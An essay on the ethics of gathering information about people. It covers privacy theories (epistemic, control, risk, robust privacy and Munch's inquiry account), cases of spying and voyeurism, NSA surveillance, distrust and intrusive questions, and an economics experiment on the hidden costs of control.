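# The moral costs of gathering information: privacy, intrusion, suspicion and access

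## How looking for the truth can wrong someone

Searching for information about a person can wrong that person, even when the searcher means well, learns the truth and does nothing with it. Such a wrong is a moral cost of inquiry, meaning a wrong or harm that lies in the act of gathering information, apart from what anyone later does with the result. Inquiry can have these costs even though people usually consider it good, and sometimes a duty. The subject of an inquiry is the person the information is about. Philosophers have mostly discussed these costs under other headings, such as privacy, trust and the ethics of belief.

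Suppose a woman suspects that her partner is lying about where he spends his Thursday evenings. He has gone out for milk and left his phone unlocked on the table, and she has picked it up. If she is going to accuse him or leave him, she ought first to find out whether he is lying. Doing either on a hunch would be unfair to him and might wreck a good relationship, and she could probably find out by reading his messages. Yet the messages are his, he has not offered to show them to her, and some come from a sister or a friend who was writing to him alone. He would have a complaint if she read them, and her having a good reason doesn't seem to remove it. The case is awkward because her reason to check before condemning him comes at least partly from what she owes him, and so, it seems, does her reason to put the phone down.

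### Inquiry as something people do

An inquiry is any step someone takes to answer a question, such as looking, asking, testing, searching or collecting records. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, have mostly asked when a person's evidence is good enough for belief. Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology* ("zetetic" means "related to inquiry"), explores what the field would look like if it covered the whole course of an inquiry. In the simple case, someone becomes curious about a question, works on it, and settles on an answer. Working on it involves many bodily actions and nearly always a choice of method. A person in the living room who wants to know whether the stove is off can walk to the kitchen. She can also drive to the office, ring a neighbour who has a key and ask him to post her the answer, or start building a device that sees through the wall. Some of these strategies are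 plainly better than others, and Friedman thinks we should be able to use the norms of inquiry to work out which.

An action counts as inquiry because of its aim. Matthews, in *Fit-Related Reasons to Inquire*, compares a detective who knocks on her neighbour's door to talk to a murder suspect with a woman who knocks on her neighbour's door to hand over a lemon. Only the detective is trying to find something out. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* (Steglich-Petersen 2021) argues that if inquiry has an aim, the reasons for wanting the answer are also reasons to take the means of getting it. Friedman's principle is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means.

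Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, doubts that this principle belongs to a special, purely epistemic kind of norm. A man who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has reason to go to the grocery store, and the ordinary practical norms for pursuing any goal explain why, without a separate domain of gastronomic norms. If Falbo is right, wanting to know something gives a person a reason to look for the answer but doesn't permit every way of getting it, just as wanting dinner gives a person a reason to buy groceries but doesn't permit stealing them. Even if she is wrong, being good at finding things out is different from being decent to the person one is finding out about. For the woman at the table, reading the phone is probably faster and more reliable than asking, and asking is better than waiting, but that ranking doesn't account for what each method does to her partner.

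### The duty to find out

The classic case for a duty to inquire comes from the mathematician Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner has doubts about an old ship that is about to carry emigrants across the ocean. An overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts, and he collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford finds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, however sincere he was, because his evidence gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

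Later writers tend to derive the duty from other duties. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, traces such obligations to the obligation not to harm people. For example, a driver should check that nobody is standing behind the car before backing up. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, considers how far such obligations extend and points out that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help anybody.

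It is also puzzling why looking for information should be better than not looking. The philosopher Holly Smith imagines Claire, a manager who has to lay someone off. Justice calls for dismissing the least productive employee, but if Claire does not know who that is, the second-best rule is to dismiss the most recent hire. If a person's duties depend on what she believes, Claire will do her duty whether or not she looks into the matter, and looking seems only to swap one duty for another. Smith compares her to someone who can promise to feed either one friend's cat or another friend's goldfish. The promise about the cat is weightier, but that is no reason to prefer making it. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, replies that the cases differ because dismissing the employee she believes to be least productive brings Claire closer to the ideal of justice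 in layoffs, and that her duty to look derives from this.

If this picture is right, a derived duty presumably binds us only within limits. Someone who must be at the airport at 9:30 may have to leave home by 8:45 (the example is Swenson's), but that does not mean he may take a neighbour's car to get there. Likewise, Claire should study the output figures, but nothing so far shows that she may read her employees' private mail to learn which of them is slacking.

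We sometimes seem to owe inquiry to the person it concerns. In Clifford's second case, agitators on an island accuse respected citizens of stealing children from their families. A commission investigates and clears the accused, on evidence the agitators could easily have found. *Do Your Homework!*, a paper in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, uses cases like this to argue for a "degree of inquiry right". It starts from Joseph Raz's theory that a person has a right when some part of his well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. Reputation and close relationships are large parts of anyone's well-being, and both consist partly in what other people believe. So a person has a right that others investigate up to a certain threshold before they believe something that damages those interests.

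The right is modest. A rumour that a colleague once drove drunk is not enough reason to believe he did, but a video of him at the wheel saying he is too drunk to drive would be. The paper does not say exactly how much evidence is needed, but suggests, roughly, that a believer should be able to answer the most demanding reasonable objections from the person concerned. Other duties can also override the right. For example, a cancer surgeon who spends his spare time on research need not stop to check gossip about a resident's love life.

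Gathering enough evidence to meet the threshold can be uncomfortable for the person it protects. *Do Your Homework!* takes an example from earlier literature. Mark has been sober for eight months and gets through a reception without a drink, but a speaker spills wine on his sleeve. His partner Maria smells it when he comes home and concludes that he has started drinking again. According to the paper, she settles the question too quickly and should have had more evidence, such as the smell of his breath or his own account. But Mark might well resent her sniffing at him, or asking. The paper concedes in a footnote that privacy may sometimes oblige people to leave a matter alone, and tentatively suggests that once a claim is out in the open, people should either ignore it or make sure of it.

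That answer suggests that the right is best read as forbidding us to believe ill of someone without inquiry. A person can respect it either by inquiring or by withholding belief, so it does not by itself require the woman to read her partner's messages. The pressure to read them comes from her eventually having to decide whether to stay with him.

### What the moral cost of an inquiry is not

Every inquiry takes time, money and attention, usually the inquirer's own. The shipowner's overhaul would have been expensive, but it would have wronged nobody. Reading someone else's unlocked phone can wrong them, and part of the problem is that it takes almost no effort.

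The harm of misusing information is also separate from the wrong of how it was gathered. In one American case, a stalker used information from a company called Docusearch to find out where a woman worked, and then killed her. The company had got the information by pretexting, which means pretending to be someone else or giving a false reason for asking. That deception came before the murder and didn't depend on what the stalker did later. An essay in The Point goes further, arguing that secret monitoring is itself a harm, even to someone who never finds out.

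Doxastic wronging, the alleged wrong of merely believing something bad about a person, is harder to separate from the wrong of inquiring. Rima Basu gives the example of a racist hermit who finds a man's photograph in a discarded alumni newsletter and concludes that the man smells of curry. The belief is true, because the man has just cooked a curry. The hermit will never meet him or tell anybody, but Basu holds that the belief still wrongs the man. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that beliefs can wrong anyone, even when they appear to.

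DiDomenico, in *The Epistemic Insignificance of Doxastic Wronging*, places the error in the steps that lead to a belief rather than in the belief itself. Two diners, Kyle and Monique, each come to believe that a young black woman in a restaurant is a waitress. Kyle infers it from her race and some statistics, Monique from the woman's apron and the two carafes of water she is carrying. Their beliefs are much the same, but only Kyle seems to wrong anyone. DiDomenico adds that people can control what they ask, consider and look for, whereas they cannot choose what to believe. That seems to be an advantage of the view, though the dispute continues, and Lippert-Rasmussen (2026), in *Are Stereotypers Wronged When Stereotyped?*, extends it to people who stereotype others.

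Looking for the truth can wrong someone whether or not beliefs themselves can. Suppose a woman reads her partner's messages without his permission and learns that he spends his Thursdays with a grief counsellor. She now thinks better of him, on excellent evidence. None of her beliefs wrong him, but she wronged him by reading his messages.

### Five ways to wrong the subject

The wrongs that an inquiry can do to its subject fall into five main kinds.

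1. Intrusion is looking into or entering, without permission, what a person has a right to keep closed. A man stands in a flower bed and watches his neighbours through their bedroom window.
2. Shown suspicion is letting someone see that one doubts them when they had a claim to trust. A husband asks his wife for the hotel receipt from her work trip.
3. Compilation is putting together facts that are each harmless or public until they reveal more than any of them did alone. Someone works out from a stranger's race results, holiday photographs and choir schedule when her house stands empty.
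4. Unpermitted entry is getting the power to look, through a key, a password or an account, without leave from anyone entitled to give it. A clerk guesses a colleague's password to fetch a file that concerns only himself.
5. Deception is getting information by a lie. An investigator rings a telephone company, claims to be one of its customers, and asks for "his" call records.

One search can involve several of these wrongs, and avoiding one often means committing another. If the woman puts down the phone and asks her partner directly, she avoids intruding but reveals her suspicion. If she gets a friend to text him under a false name, she hides her suspicion, but the friend lies to him.

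### Whether good ends license spying

Allen (2008), in *The Virtuous Spy*, begins with a similar predicament. She asks whether there is any reason not to spy if you suspect that something is going on behind your back, are able to spy, and would put the facts to good use. She defines spying as secretly monitoring or investigating another person's beliefs, intentions, actions or capacities. She distinguishes it from open surveillance, which its target knows about, and from prying, which is asking someone meddlesome questions face to face.

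She answers that spying on other adults is wrong unless something outweighs the presumption against it, because it resembles cheating. The spy takes advantage of people who trust others to keep to the rules. She allows exceptions when a person has a genuine obligation to care for someone, or to defend others or herself. Even when spying is permissible or a duty, some methods are still wrong. A parent may try to stop a man who is abusing his daughter, but may not bug the office of the man's psychotherapist.

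Allen relies heavily on the limit on methods in judging her cases. Glenn Michael, a father in Mississippi, wanted custody of his six-year-old daughter. He crept up to the bedroom window of the house where his ex-wife lived with another woman, Rita Plaxico, and saw the two of them having sex. He fetched a camera from his car, took semi-nude photographs and gave them to the court, and he won custody. Plaxico sued him for invasion of privacy and lost. Allen thinks the courts were wrong, because even if he was the better parent, he should have used fairer and less invasive means. She makes a similar criticism of Hewlett-Packard, whose investigators used pretexting to get telephone records while looking for the source of leaks from the board. The company had a legitimate interest in stopping the leaks, but frank conversations or changes of personnel might have stopped them.

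Allen disagrees with the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who held in 1971 that a man may secretly investigate the woman he means to marry, since love leaves no privacy between them. She accepts that couples owe each other information and explanations, but not that one of them may therefore take what the other fails to give. An employer owes a worker her annual wage statement, and if it does not arrive she may demand it and ask why, but she may not break into the files. This seems right, and it matters well beyond romance, because people probably defend searches most often by saying "I have a right to know". That defence may show that the subject should answer, but it takes a further argument to show that the inquirer may look for herself.

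For Allen, that argument is self-protection. In 2006, while running for Attorney General of New York, Jeanine Pirro suspected her husband of an affair with one of her friends. He had been unfaithful before and had tricked her into signing fraudulent tax forms, and press reports about him had already caused one of her campaigns to fail. Allen thinks Pirro was justified in spying on him, but not in bugging the family yacht, as she planned. The bug would have picked up the conversations of everyone aboard, when she only needed to know whether he was having an affair. The same objection applies to scrolling through a partner's whole message history.

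Allen also says that an unfaithful partner deserves a polite confrontation before any spying, or instead of it. This is of limited help to someone who suspects a lie, since a liar will deny it and be more careful afterwards. Pirro could discount her husband's denials because he had a long record of deceiving her. The woman with the phone has a suspicion about Thursdays but, as far as the case is described, no such record to go on, so on Allen's view she should ask him.

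## Spying that is never discovered and never used

In January 1980 the journalist Gay Talese received an anonymous letter from a man in Colorado who had bought a motel to watch its guests. The man, Gerald Foos, had built what Talese's publisher, Grove Atlantic, calls an "observation platform" under the roof, with vents through which he could look down into the rooms. Talese visited him and watched from the platform too. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) recounts that Foos repeatedly called his behaviour harmless because the guests were unaware of it. Wheelwright's *The Orgy Next Door* (2017) quotes a similar justification from Talese's book *The Voyeur's Motel* (2016): "there's no violation of privacy if no one complains."

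Foos is a poor test of that claim, because he did not keep what he saw to himself. He sent Talese his journals, and a man who later bought the motel told a newspaper that Foos had several times invited him to watch guests. According to Wheelwright, Foos also planted sexual paraphernalia in a room to see whether people would use it, and followed women home. Talese then published descriptions of the guests without asking them, although Foos had their names and addresses. The journals are also unreliable. The Washington Post found that Foos had sold the motel in 1980 and did not get it back for eight years. Talese disavowed the book, saying he should not have believed a word Foos told him, but soon withdrew the disavowal.

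Philosophers therefore use simpler cases. Lowry Pressly gives one in his book *The Right to Oblivion*, which The Tangent Space's blog post *What is privacy and why is it good?* (2026) summarises. A hotel manager spies on a guest who reads for a bit and goes to sleep. The manager tells nobody, does nothing with what he has learned and perhaps forgets it, and the guest never finds out.

### Whether perfect voyeurism is wrong

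Tony Doyle, in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), defends something close to what Foos said. Perfect voyeurism is covert watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicises, and Doyle argues that there is nothing wrong with it. He examines and rejects attempts by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor to show otherwise. But he holds that voyeurism can do grave harm once someone detects or publicises it, and to that extent deserves severe punishment.

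Doyle denies only that the watching itself, apart from any risk of discovery, wrongs the guest. A person could accept this and still condemn every actual voyeur for risking other people's peace of mind, because nobody lying above a motel room can be sure that he will never be discovered. A board may creak, his wife may talk, and a man who keeps a journal probably hopes that someone will read it. She could also argue that the perfect case still bothers us because we learned to disapprove of voyeurs from the ones who get caught, and the disapproval persists when the usual reasons for it are gone.

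Benn had argued in 1971 that secret watching wrongs the guest because it fails to respect him as a person who makes his own choices. The guest decides what to do in the belief that he is alone, and the watcher has secretly made that belief false for reasons the guest could not share. Doyle could reply that the guest still read his book and slept, just as he intended. But Benn objects to the deception, whether or not it disrupts the guest's plans. His objection fits Foos especially well, because Foos charged people for a closed room after fitting it with a vent. Allen's comparison of spying with cheating applies to him almost literally. To dismiss Benn's objection, a defender of perfect voyeurism seems to need the premise that an act which harms nobody wrongs nobody, which is the point in dispute. Benn's objection therefore stands, although it doesn't establish how serious the wrong is.

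John Draeger, in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011), suggests that the voyeur's wrong is fairly minor, "something of a moral misdemeanor". He thinks voyeurism is troubling even without harm or deceit, because people show respect for one another partly by following social conventions, and the voyeur breaks them. Most people think that mocking a friend behind his back wrongs the friend even if he never hears of it, which suggests that a voyeur can show disrespect even if nobody ever sees him do it.

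Boonin disputes Doyle's other assumption, that a guest who never finds out is unharmed, and rejects the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you. Pressly's essay in The Point includes one argument against the adage. People who discover a betrayal are upset because someone betrayed them. If the only harm were the upset, they would have nothing to be upset about, so the betrayal must have been bad for them before they knew.

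Boonin's later work on harm to the dead supports this reply with the more general claim that frustrating someone's desires can harm him whether or not he notices. The usual objection to such views is Derek Parfit's example of a stranger on a train. You learn that she is ill, hope she recovers, and never hear of her again. If she does recover, it is hard to believe that your life has gone better. But the guest's desire is about his own body in his own room, so it is much more plausible that frustrating it harms him. Boonin's reply therefore works for anyone who thinks a person's life can go badly in ways he never experiences. A hedonist, who thinks that only experiences count, will side with Doyle.

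Pressly's own account of the harm is more unusual. He imagines a bored hacker on the other side of the world who sees everything you type and tells nobody. You are ashamed of your interest in graffiti, and she knows how many hours you spend reading about it. Pressly argues that you can no longer be someone who never cared for graffiti, because for one other person the matter is settled. He denies that the harm is a loss of control over how you present yourself, since you can still campaign against graffiti all your life and be remembered for it, just as you wanted. Véliz, in *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, similarly argues that privacy and control over self-presentation are closely connected but not the same thing.

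This reply is weaker than the other two. Pressly is unsure whether the harm lasts after the watcher has forgotten, and in the stripped-down case the manager may well forget by morning. The reply also applies too widely. A cleaner who opens the wrong door by an honest mistake learns something about the guest and settles it just as firmly in her mind, but she hardly wrongs him. Being known may be bad for the guest, but it doesn't distinguish the spy from the cleaner. Pressly partly concedes this when he says it might not make sense to separate being known from being known without permission.

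His book seems to locate the wrong in trying to find something out rather than in knowing it. Privacy protects what he calls oblivion, a state in which there is no information about someone to be had, only ambiguity. The Tangent Space gives the example of a person who has gone to the bathroom. Trying to find out what he is doing in there would violate his privacy even if the attempt failed. The post also objects that oblivion looks all-or-nothing, whereas a man at home with only his wife has some privacy, though less than if he were alone.

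### Data that nobody reads

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet and telephone data on a vast scale. Foos looked at the people he spied on, but for the most part nobody at the NSA ever looked at what it had collected about any given person.

Whether this took away people's privacy depends on what privacy is. On the epistemic account, you have privacy about a fact with regard to another person if and only if that person neither knows it nor rationally believes it. This explains ordinary cases well. A peeping Tom learns what you look like naked, and a friend who passes on your secret gives someone else knowledge you meant to withhold. On the control account, roughly, you have privacy to the extent that you control who can access information about you.

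In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Kevin Macnish argues that the control account of privacy is mistaken. He concludes that the NSA mostly did not violate the privacy of the people whose data it collected, though it may have wronged them in some other way. Schneider (2025) describes one of his examples in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?* You leave your diary on a table in a coffee shop, and half an hour later a stranger hands it back unopened. You lost control of the diary, but you do not seem to have lost any privacy.

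That seems right about the coffee shop, but the NSA set out to get its data, while the stranger never set out to get the diary. A stranger who photographed every page and put the pictures in a drawer would be more like the agency, and far fewer people would say you had nothing to complain about. Some control theorists can also accept Macnish's verdict on the diary. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, mention a version of the theory on which you keep control as long as the information does not flow to anyone, or flows from you if it does.

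The epistemic account has trouble with the photographs in the drawer. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, calls the problem of explaining how someone can violate your right to privacy while leaving your privacy intact the alignment challenge. In his case Incomplete Investigation, Barrack secretly installs a camera in Dough's house and never looks at the footage. In another, Mistaken Conclusion, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about her. Nobody can know a falsehood, so on the epistemic account Linda's privacy is intact. Yet surely both Linda and Dough have a complaint.

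Schneider finds it unsatisfying to say that Shoshana attempted to violate Linda's privacy and failed. Suppose an employer opens a worker's letter from her healthcare provider and reads that she has Covid, but the test was a false positive. It would be odd to say that he merely attempted to invade her privacy. It would be odder still to say that someone who hacked into a medical database violated the privacy only of the patients whose diagnoses were correct. Schneider would rather loosen the requirement of truth, so that a person can also lose privacy when someone forms a false belief about her that is reasonable, or perhaps just based on an authentic source. This covers the employer's case, but it covers Linda's only if a belief still counts when someone draws it from a genuine diary by terrible reasoning.

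Munch and Mainz argue that people can lose privacy when others perceive their private matters, even if the others form no beliefs as a result. In their example, a drunk man X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photograph of her. He knows he often hallucinates when drunk, so he takes the picture for a hallucination. He forms no belief about her, but she still loses some privacy. This seems right, and it would also cover a voyeur who watches the same guest every night and learns nothing new. The argument doesn't show that Dough has lost privacy, since Barrack has neither perceived nor believed anything.

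### Looking and gaining the power to look

Björn Lundgren keeps the epistemic account of privacy but widens the right. He argues that people can violate a right by risking what it protects, so the right to privacy includes a right that others not put one's privacy at substantial risk. Barrack's footage puts Dough's privacy at risk even if no one ever uses it. Munch objects that this answer depends on a disputed theory about rights in general. He also objects that it gives the wrong result if Shoshana reasons so badly that she had almost no chance of learning anything true, because Linda's complaint would seem just as good in that case.

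In her 2024 book on the ethics of privacy and surveillance, Carissa Véliz answers with an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Some goods are robustly demanding, meaning that having them requires some assurance about what would happen if things were different. If your partner would stop caring for you as soon as you lost your looks, Pettit thinks, what you have now isn't really love. Véliz thinks the right to privacy is a right to robust privacy in this sense. A person violates it if he secures a position from which he can invade your privacy and intends to do so now, later or in some other circumstances. Barrack has secured such a position, and so has Shoshana, who could go back and read the diary properly.

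The problem is that this makes the right to privacy very broad. Schneider considers a roommate who isn't reading your diary but would if the two of you fell out. As Schneider reads Véliz, the roommate is already violating your right to privacy, which seems to stretch the right too far. Someone whose love is shallow fails to love you without violating a right to be loved, and the roommate may similarly be a bad roommate without violating your right to privacy.

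Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a similar problem for control accounts in 1975. Suppose your neighbour invents an X-ray device that lets him look through walls. You can no longer keep him from seeing you by going home and closing the door, so you have lost control over who can look at you. But Thomson says that he does not violate your right to privacy until he trains the device on your house. *Doubts About the Right to Privacy*, a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises the wider view behind this. Thomson holds that people have a right not to be looked at, which they waive when they walk down the street but not when they are at home.

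Munch uses the example against Véliz. In Acquiring the Means, Sophia buys an X-ray device, planning to spy on Miranda, but never does. She has deliberately put herself in a position to invade Miranda's privacy easily, and she intended to invade it, so she is a violator under Véliz's condition. Munch sides with Thomson and thinks Sophia has violated nothing.

He proposes that every act that violates the right to privacy is part of an inquiry, a step that someone takes to answer a question. People can begin an inquiry and never finish it, as Barrack does, or finish it and get everything wrong, as Shoshana does. This explains how someone can violate the right to privacy without anyone losing privacy, and it keeps the right connected to privacy, because inquiry is how people normally come to know things. Sophia has only acquired the means to inquire. The proposal states a necessary condition,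 so it leaves open which inquiries are wrong and why.

An example from Andrei Marmor challenges Munch's account. Bob is playing with his new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. He isn't trying to find anything out, but Marmor is inclined to say that he has inadvertently violated her right to privacy. Munch accepts this and amends his account by analogy with criminal law, which recognises negligent as well as intentional killing. On the amended account, the right to privacy can also cover steps that could form part of an inquiry, even when the person taking them has no question in mind.

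In the table, "yes" means that the act violates the right to privacy according to that account. For the inquiry account, it means only that the act may violate the right. The epistemic row assumes that only a loss of privacy can violate the right, and the control row shows the simple form of the control account.

| Account | Incomplete Investigation (camera installed, footage unwatched) | Mistaken Conclusion (diary read, only false beliefs formed) | Acquiring the Means (device bought, never used) | Marmor's careless X-ray user |
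|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | No | No | No | Only if he learns something |
| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk (Lundgren) | Yes | Yes, unless she had almost no chance of learning anything | Yes, if she was likely to use it | Yes, if he was likely to learn something |
| Robust privacy (Véliz) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if he learns something, since he had no intention to spy |
| Inquiry (Munch) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, after the amendment |

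Munch's account gives the verdicts that he and Marmor find intuitive, but the amendment creates some difficulty, because buying an X-ray device could also be part of an inquiry. To conclude that Sophia doesn't violate the right, Munch has to say that only the direct means of answering a question count, and he says little about what makes a means direct. Thomson's principle has the opposite problem. If only looking violates the right, then Barrack doesn't seem to violate it either, since he only has the power to look at Dough's footage.

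It may be better to draw the line according to whether the thing acquired already holds information about the subject. Barrack's footage and the NSA's data both do. Sophia's device holds nothing about Miranda, and Sophia could return it to the shop without Miranda ever having been involved. On this test, collecting data about someone is a step in an inquiry into her even if nobody reads it, which is what Munch needed.

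Gaining the power to look, or access acquisition, can be wrong even if nobody looks. Sophia is an easy case for Thomson because she took nothing of Miranda's. Suppose she had secretly copied Miranda's house key instead. The key holds no information about Miranda's life, but it opens only her door, and she gets to decide who has a copy. Miranda could demand the copy back, and she could reasonably want the lock changed even if she were certain that Sophia had never used it. The same goes for a password, whether a colleague or an AI system obtains it. Véliz is right that this wrongs Miranda before anyone has looked. Thomson may still be right that it doesn't violate her right to privacy, since the wrong could lie in taking access that was Miranda's to grant. Véliz's example of a friend who takes a diary "just in case" also involves taking something without permission, so it gives less support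 than it seems to for a general right against other people's being able to look.

### Whether a machine can look

Suppose an agency's software searches everyone's email for a certain phrase and deletes its copy of every message that lacks the phrase. No employee reads the messages, so it may seem that nobody has looked at them.

On the epistemic account, that depends on whether anybody has learned anything. A simple search program presumably knows nothing. But an officer who sees that the search found no match in Linda's account has learned that her messages don't contain the phrase, even without reading them. Munch also points out that groups can inquire and know things, so the NSA might count as learning something about Linda even if no single officer does.

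The inquiry account gives a firmer answer, because the people who wrote the search had a goal and pursued it by running the program, even if the program has no goal of its own. Suppose a businessman has his secretary go through a rival's stolen letters and tell him only whether they mention a merger. He has looked into the letters, although he hasn't seen them. If he replaces the secretary with a program, he still gets the same answer from the same letters. This is still an intrusion, but a smaller one, because no person has read about the rival's divorce along the way.

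The replies to Doyle lead to different conclusions when a machine does the searching. The harm Pressly describes occurs only if the subject becomes fixed in another mind, so a phrase search alone does not cause it. Benn's complaint still applies, because someone who writes a letter believing it will stay closed is deceived about her situation whether a clerk or a machine opens it.

Scanning counts as looking when someone runs it to answer a question about the people whose data it goes through, even if no human reads the results. If the agency's software closed Linda's account because of a match and never told an employee, it would be very strange to reassure her that nobody had looked. Mail servers and backup systems also copy every character of a message, but they do it to deliver or store the message, and nobody is using them to find out about the writer.

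The case is less clear for software that has no fixed question, such as a language model told to go through a mailbox and report anything odd. The user doesn't want to know any particular thing, and the software selects what to look for. On Munch's amended account, this can still violate the right to privacy, because going through a mailbox could be part of an inquiry. It probably intrudes more than the phrase search does, since every message is relevant to the task.

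## Suspicion, intrusive questions and demands for proof

Checking on someone openly can also wrong them. For example, a husband might ask his wife for the hotel receipt from her work trip. He hasn't gone through her bag or her email, and she is free to say no. The receipt is dull, and she was about to send it to her accounts department anyway, so what he learns from it can hardly wrong her. If his request wrongs her, it is because it shows her that he thinks she may be lying.

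### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the difference with an alarm clock. You rely on the clock to go off when you plan your morning, and you may be disappointed if it breaks, but it hasn't betrayed you. People can rely on one another in the same way. Baier's example is Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On her view, betrayal becomes possible when we rely on someone's goodwill rather than their habits or self-interest.

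Philosophers dispute the role of goodwill in trust. We seem to trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zac Cogley proposes instead that to trust someone is to think that she owes us goodwill. This excludes the trickster, who doesn't think his victim owes him goodwill.

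Whatever the right account of trust is, trusting someone involves leaving them some freedom to let you down. Monitoring them reduces that freedom, and past a certain point, more monitoring means less trust. For example, a husband who believes his wife only after seeing the receipt is relying on the receipt rather than trusting her.

Many checks are compatible with trust, though, because we usually trust people to do particular things, and doing them takes competence as well as willingness. A nurse who counts the sponges after an operation is guarding against a mistake, and the surgeon has no good reason to take it as a comment on his honesty. People can also act trustingly while they have doubts. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping that the trust will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. So the husband can refrain from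 asking even if he can't stop doubting his wife's honesty.

None of this yet shows that checking is wrong. A landlord who asks a new tenant for references doesn't trust him, but the tenant has no complaint, because they have just met. A claim to be trusted seems to come from a shared history, or from a relationship that both sides have built on trust. The wife has been honest for years. If she had lied about her last three trips, her claim would be much weaker, and asking her for a receipt might even be generous.

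### How distrust keeps itself going

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz argues that distrust has moral and epistemic risks, though people tend to think of it as the safe alternative to trust. Many of these risks fall on the person distrusted. Distrust is apt when it responds to ill will, a lack of integrity or incompetence. A distrustful person may be sincerely afraid but wrong about all three, and so shut out somebody who has done nothing to deserve it.

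Distrusting someone risks insulting her, because it means taking her to be malicious, dishonest or inept, and most people care a great deal about how others see them. D'Cruz distinguishes distrusting a person from signalling that distrust, since someone may keep his doubts to himself to avoid insulting her. Some groups also face these insults more than others. In a field experiment on Airbnb, hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

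Distrust also biases interpretation. Suppose the receipt shows a room for one. The suspicious husband can tell himself that his wife would have booked a single room to hide an affair. He can take any hesitation in handing over the receipt as nervousness, and promptness as a sign that she had it ready. His suspicion now shapes how he reads the receipt, so he is no longer using the receipt to test it. If he then depends on her less, he will have fewer chances to see that she is reliable, and his distrust may last because nothing corrects it.

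Worse, distrusting people can make them less trustworthy. People pick up small cues about what others expect of them, and they tend to absorb others' views of them. In a 1974 study, white interviewers sat further from black applicants and treated them more coolly. When the researchers had interviewers treat white applicants the same way, those applicants did worse. Expectations also affect which opportunities people get, and someone who expects to be thought badly of whatever she does may stop caring how she behaves. The wife who has to account for every trip may well start telling her husband less about them.

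D'Cruz recommends "humble trust", which means being sceptical of one's own feelings of distrust, staying curious about who might respond well to trust, and being committed to not distrusting people who deserve better. This is good advice for a man who is vaguely uneasy, but it helps less if he has real evidence. The wife may also prefer producing one receipt to living with months of silent doubt. If D'Cruz is right about interpretation, the receipt will probably end her husband's suspicion only if he has decided beforehand what would satisfy him.

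### Questions that leave no good answer

Asking may be more respectful than spying, but it can intrude as well as insult. According to the podcast Philosophically Speaking, the philosopher Sam Berstler argues that merely asking a question can be morally wrong and violate the right to privacy. People can decline to answer, but declining often doesn't protect their privacy.

Suppose a man at an office lunch asks a colleague whether she is pregnant. She is, and she hasn't told anybody. If she says yes, he has what he wanted. If she says it's none of his business, everyone at the table will conclude that she is pregnant, because a woman who wasn't would most likely have said so. Even a pause before she answers may give her away. She can lie, but then she has deceived her colleagues and has to keep up the lie, and in a few months they will all know that she lied.

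A simple example shows why refusing to answer gives so little protection. Suppose he asks a hundred women, ten of whom are pregnant. The ninety who aren't all say no. Of the ten who are, four say yes, three refuse and three lie. Every woman who refused is pregnant, so he learns as much from a refusal as from a yes. If half of the ninety instead refuse on principle, there are forty-eight refusals, only three of them from pregnant women, and he learns almost nothing from each one. Refusing therefore protects people with a secret only when many people without one also refuse, and they have little reason to, particularly if refusing makes them look as though they are hiding something.

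So the man can't defend himself by saying she was free not to answer, because his question put her in a position where every option had a drawback. This holds even if she lies so well that he learns nothing. On the epistemic account of privacy, she would then have no complaint, but on Munch's inquiry account she may still have one, because he asked the question.

Still, most questions are harmless, and a rule against asking would leave people with only guessing and spying. Whether a question is tolerable seems to depend on whether the asker has a stake in the answer and how freely the other person can choose what to reveal. The woman who wonders about her partner's Thursdays puts him in a bind by asking, especially if he is seeing a grief counsellor and isn't ready to talk about it. But she has to decide whether to stay with him, which gives her a stake that an inquisitive neighbour lacks.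 She could ask "How are your Thursdays going?" and let him say as much as he likes. Asking "Are you seeing someone else?" would give him less choice about what to say and would also reveal her suspicion.

### An experiment on control

Economists have tried to measure how people react to open distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students anonymously in a game. One student, the giver, had 120 units of money and chose how much to transfer to the other, the receiver, who had none. The experimenters doubled the transfer, so giving 25 units brought the receiver 50. The receiver could first either leave the giver free to choose any amount or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the group. Givers said what they would transfer in each case before they learned what the receiver had chosen.

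Free givers were fairly generous, and control made them less so. Where the minimum was 5, they transferred 25.1 units on average when free and 12.2 when controlled. With a minimum of 10 the averages were 23.0 and 17.5, and with a minimum of 20 they were 26.7 and 25.4. If givers had been purely selfish, receivers would always have gained by imposing the minimum, because a free giver would have handed over nothing. Most receivers seem to have expected control to reduce giving, since only about a quarter of them imposed the minimum of 5, though nearly half imposed the minimum of 20. When Falk and Kosfeld asked givers how they felt about control, most of those who had reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

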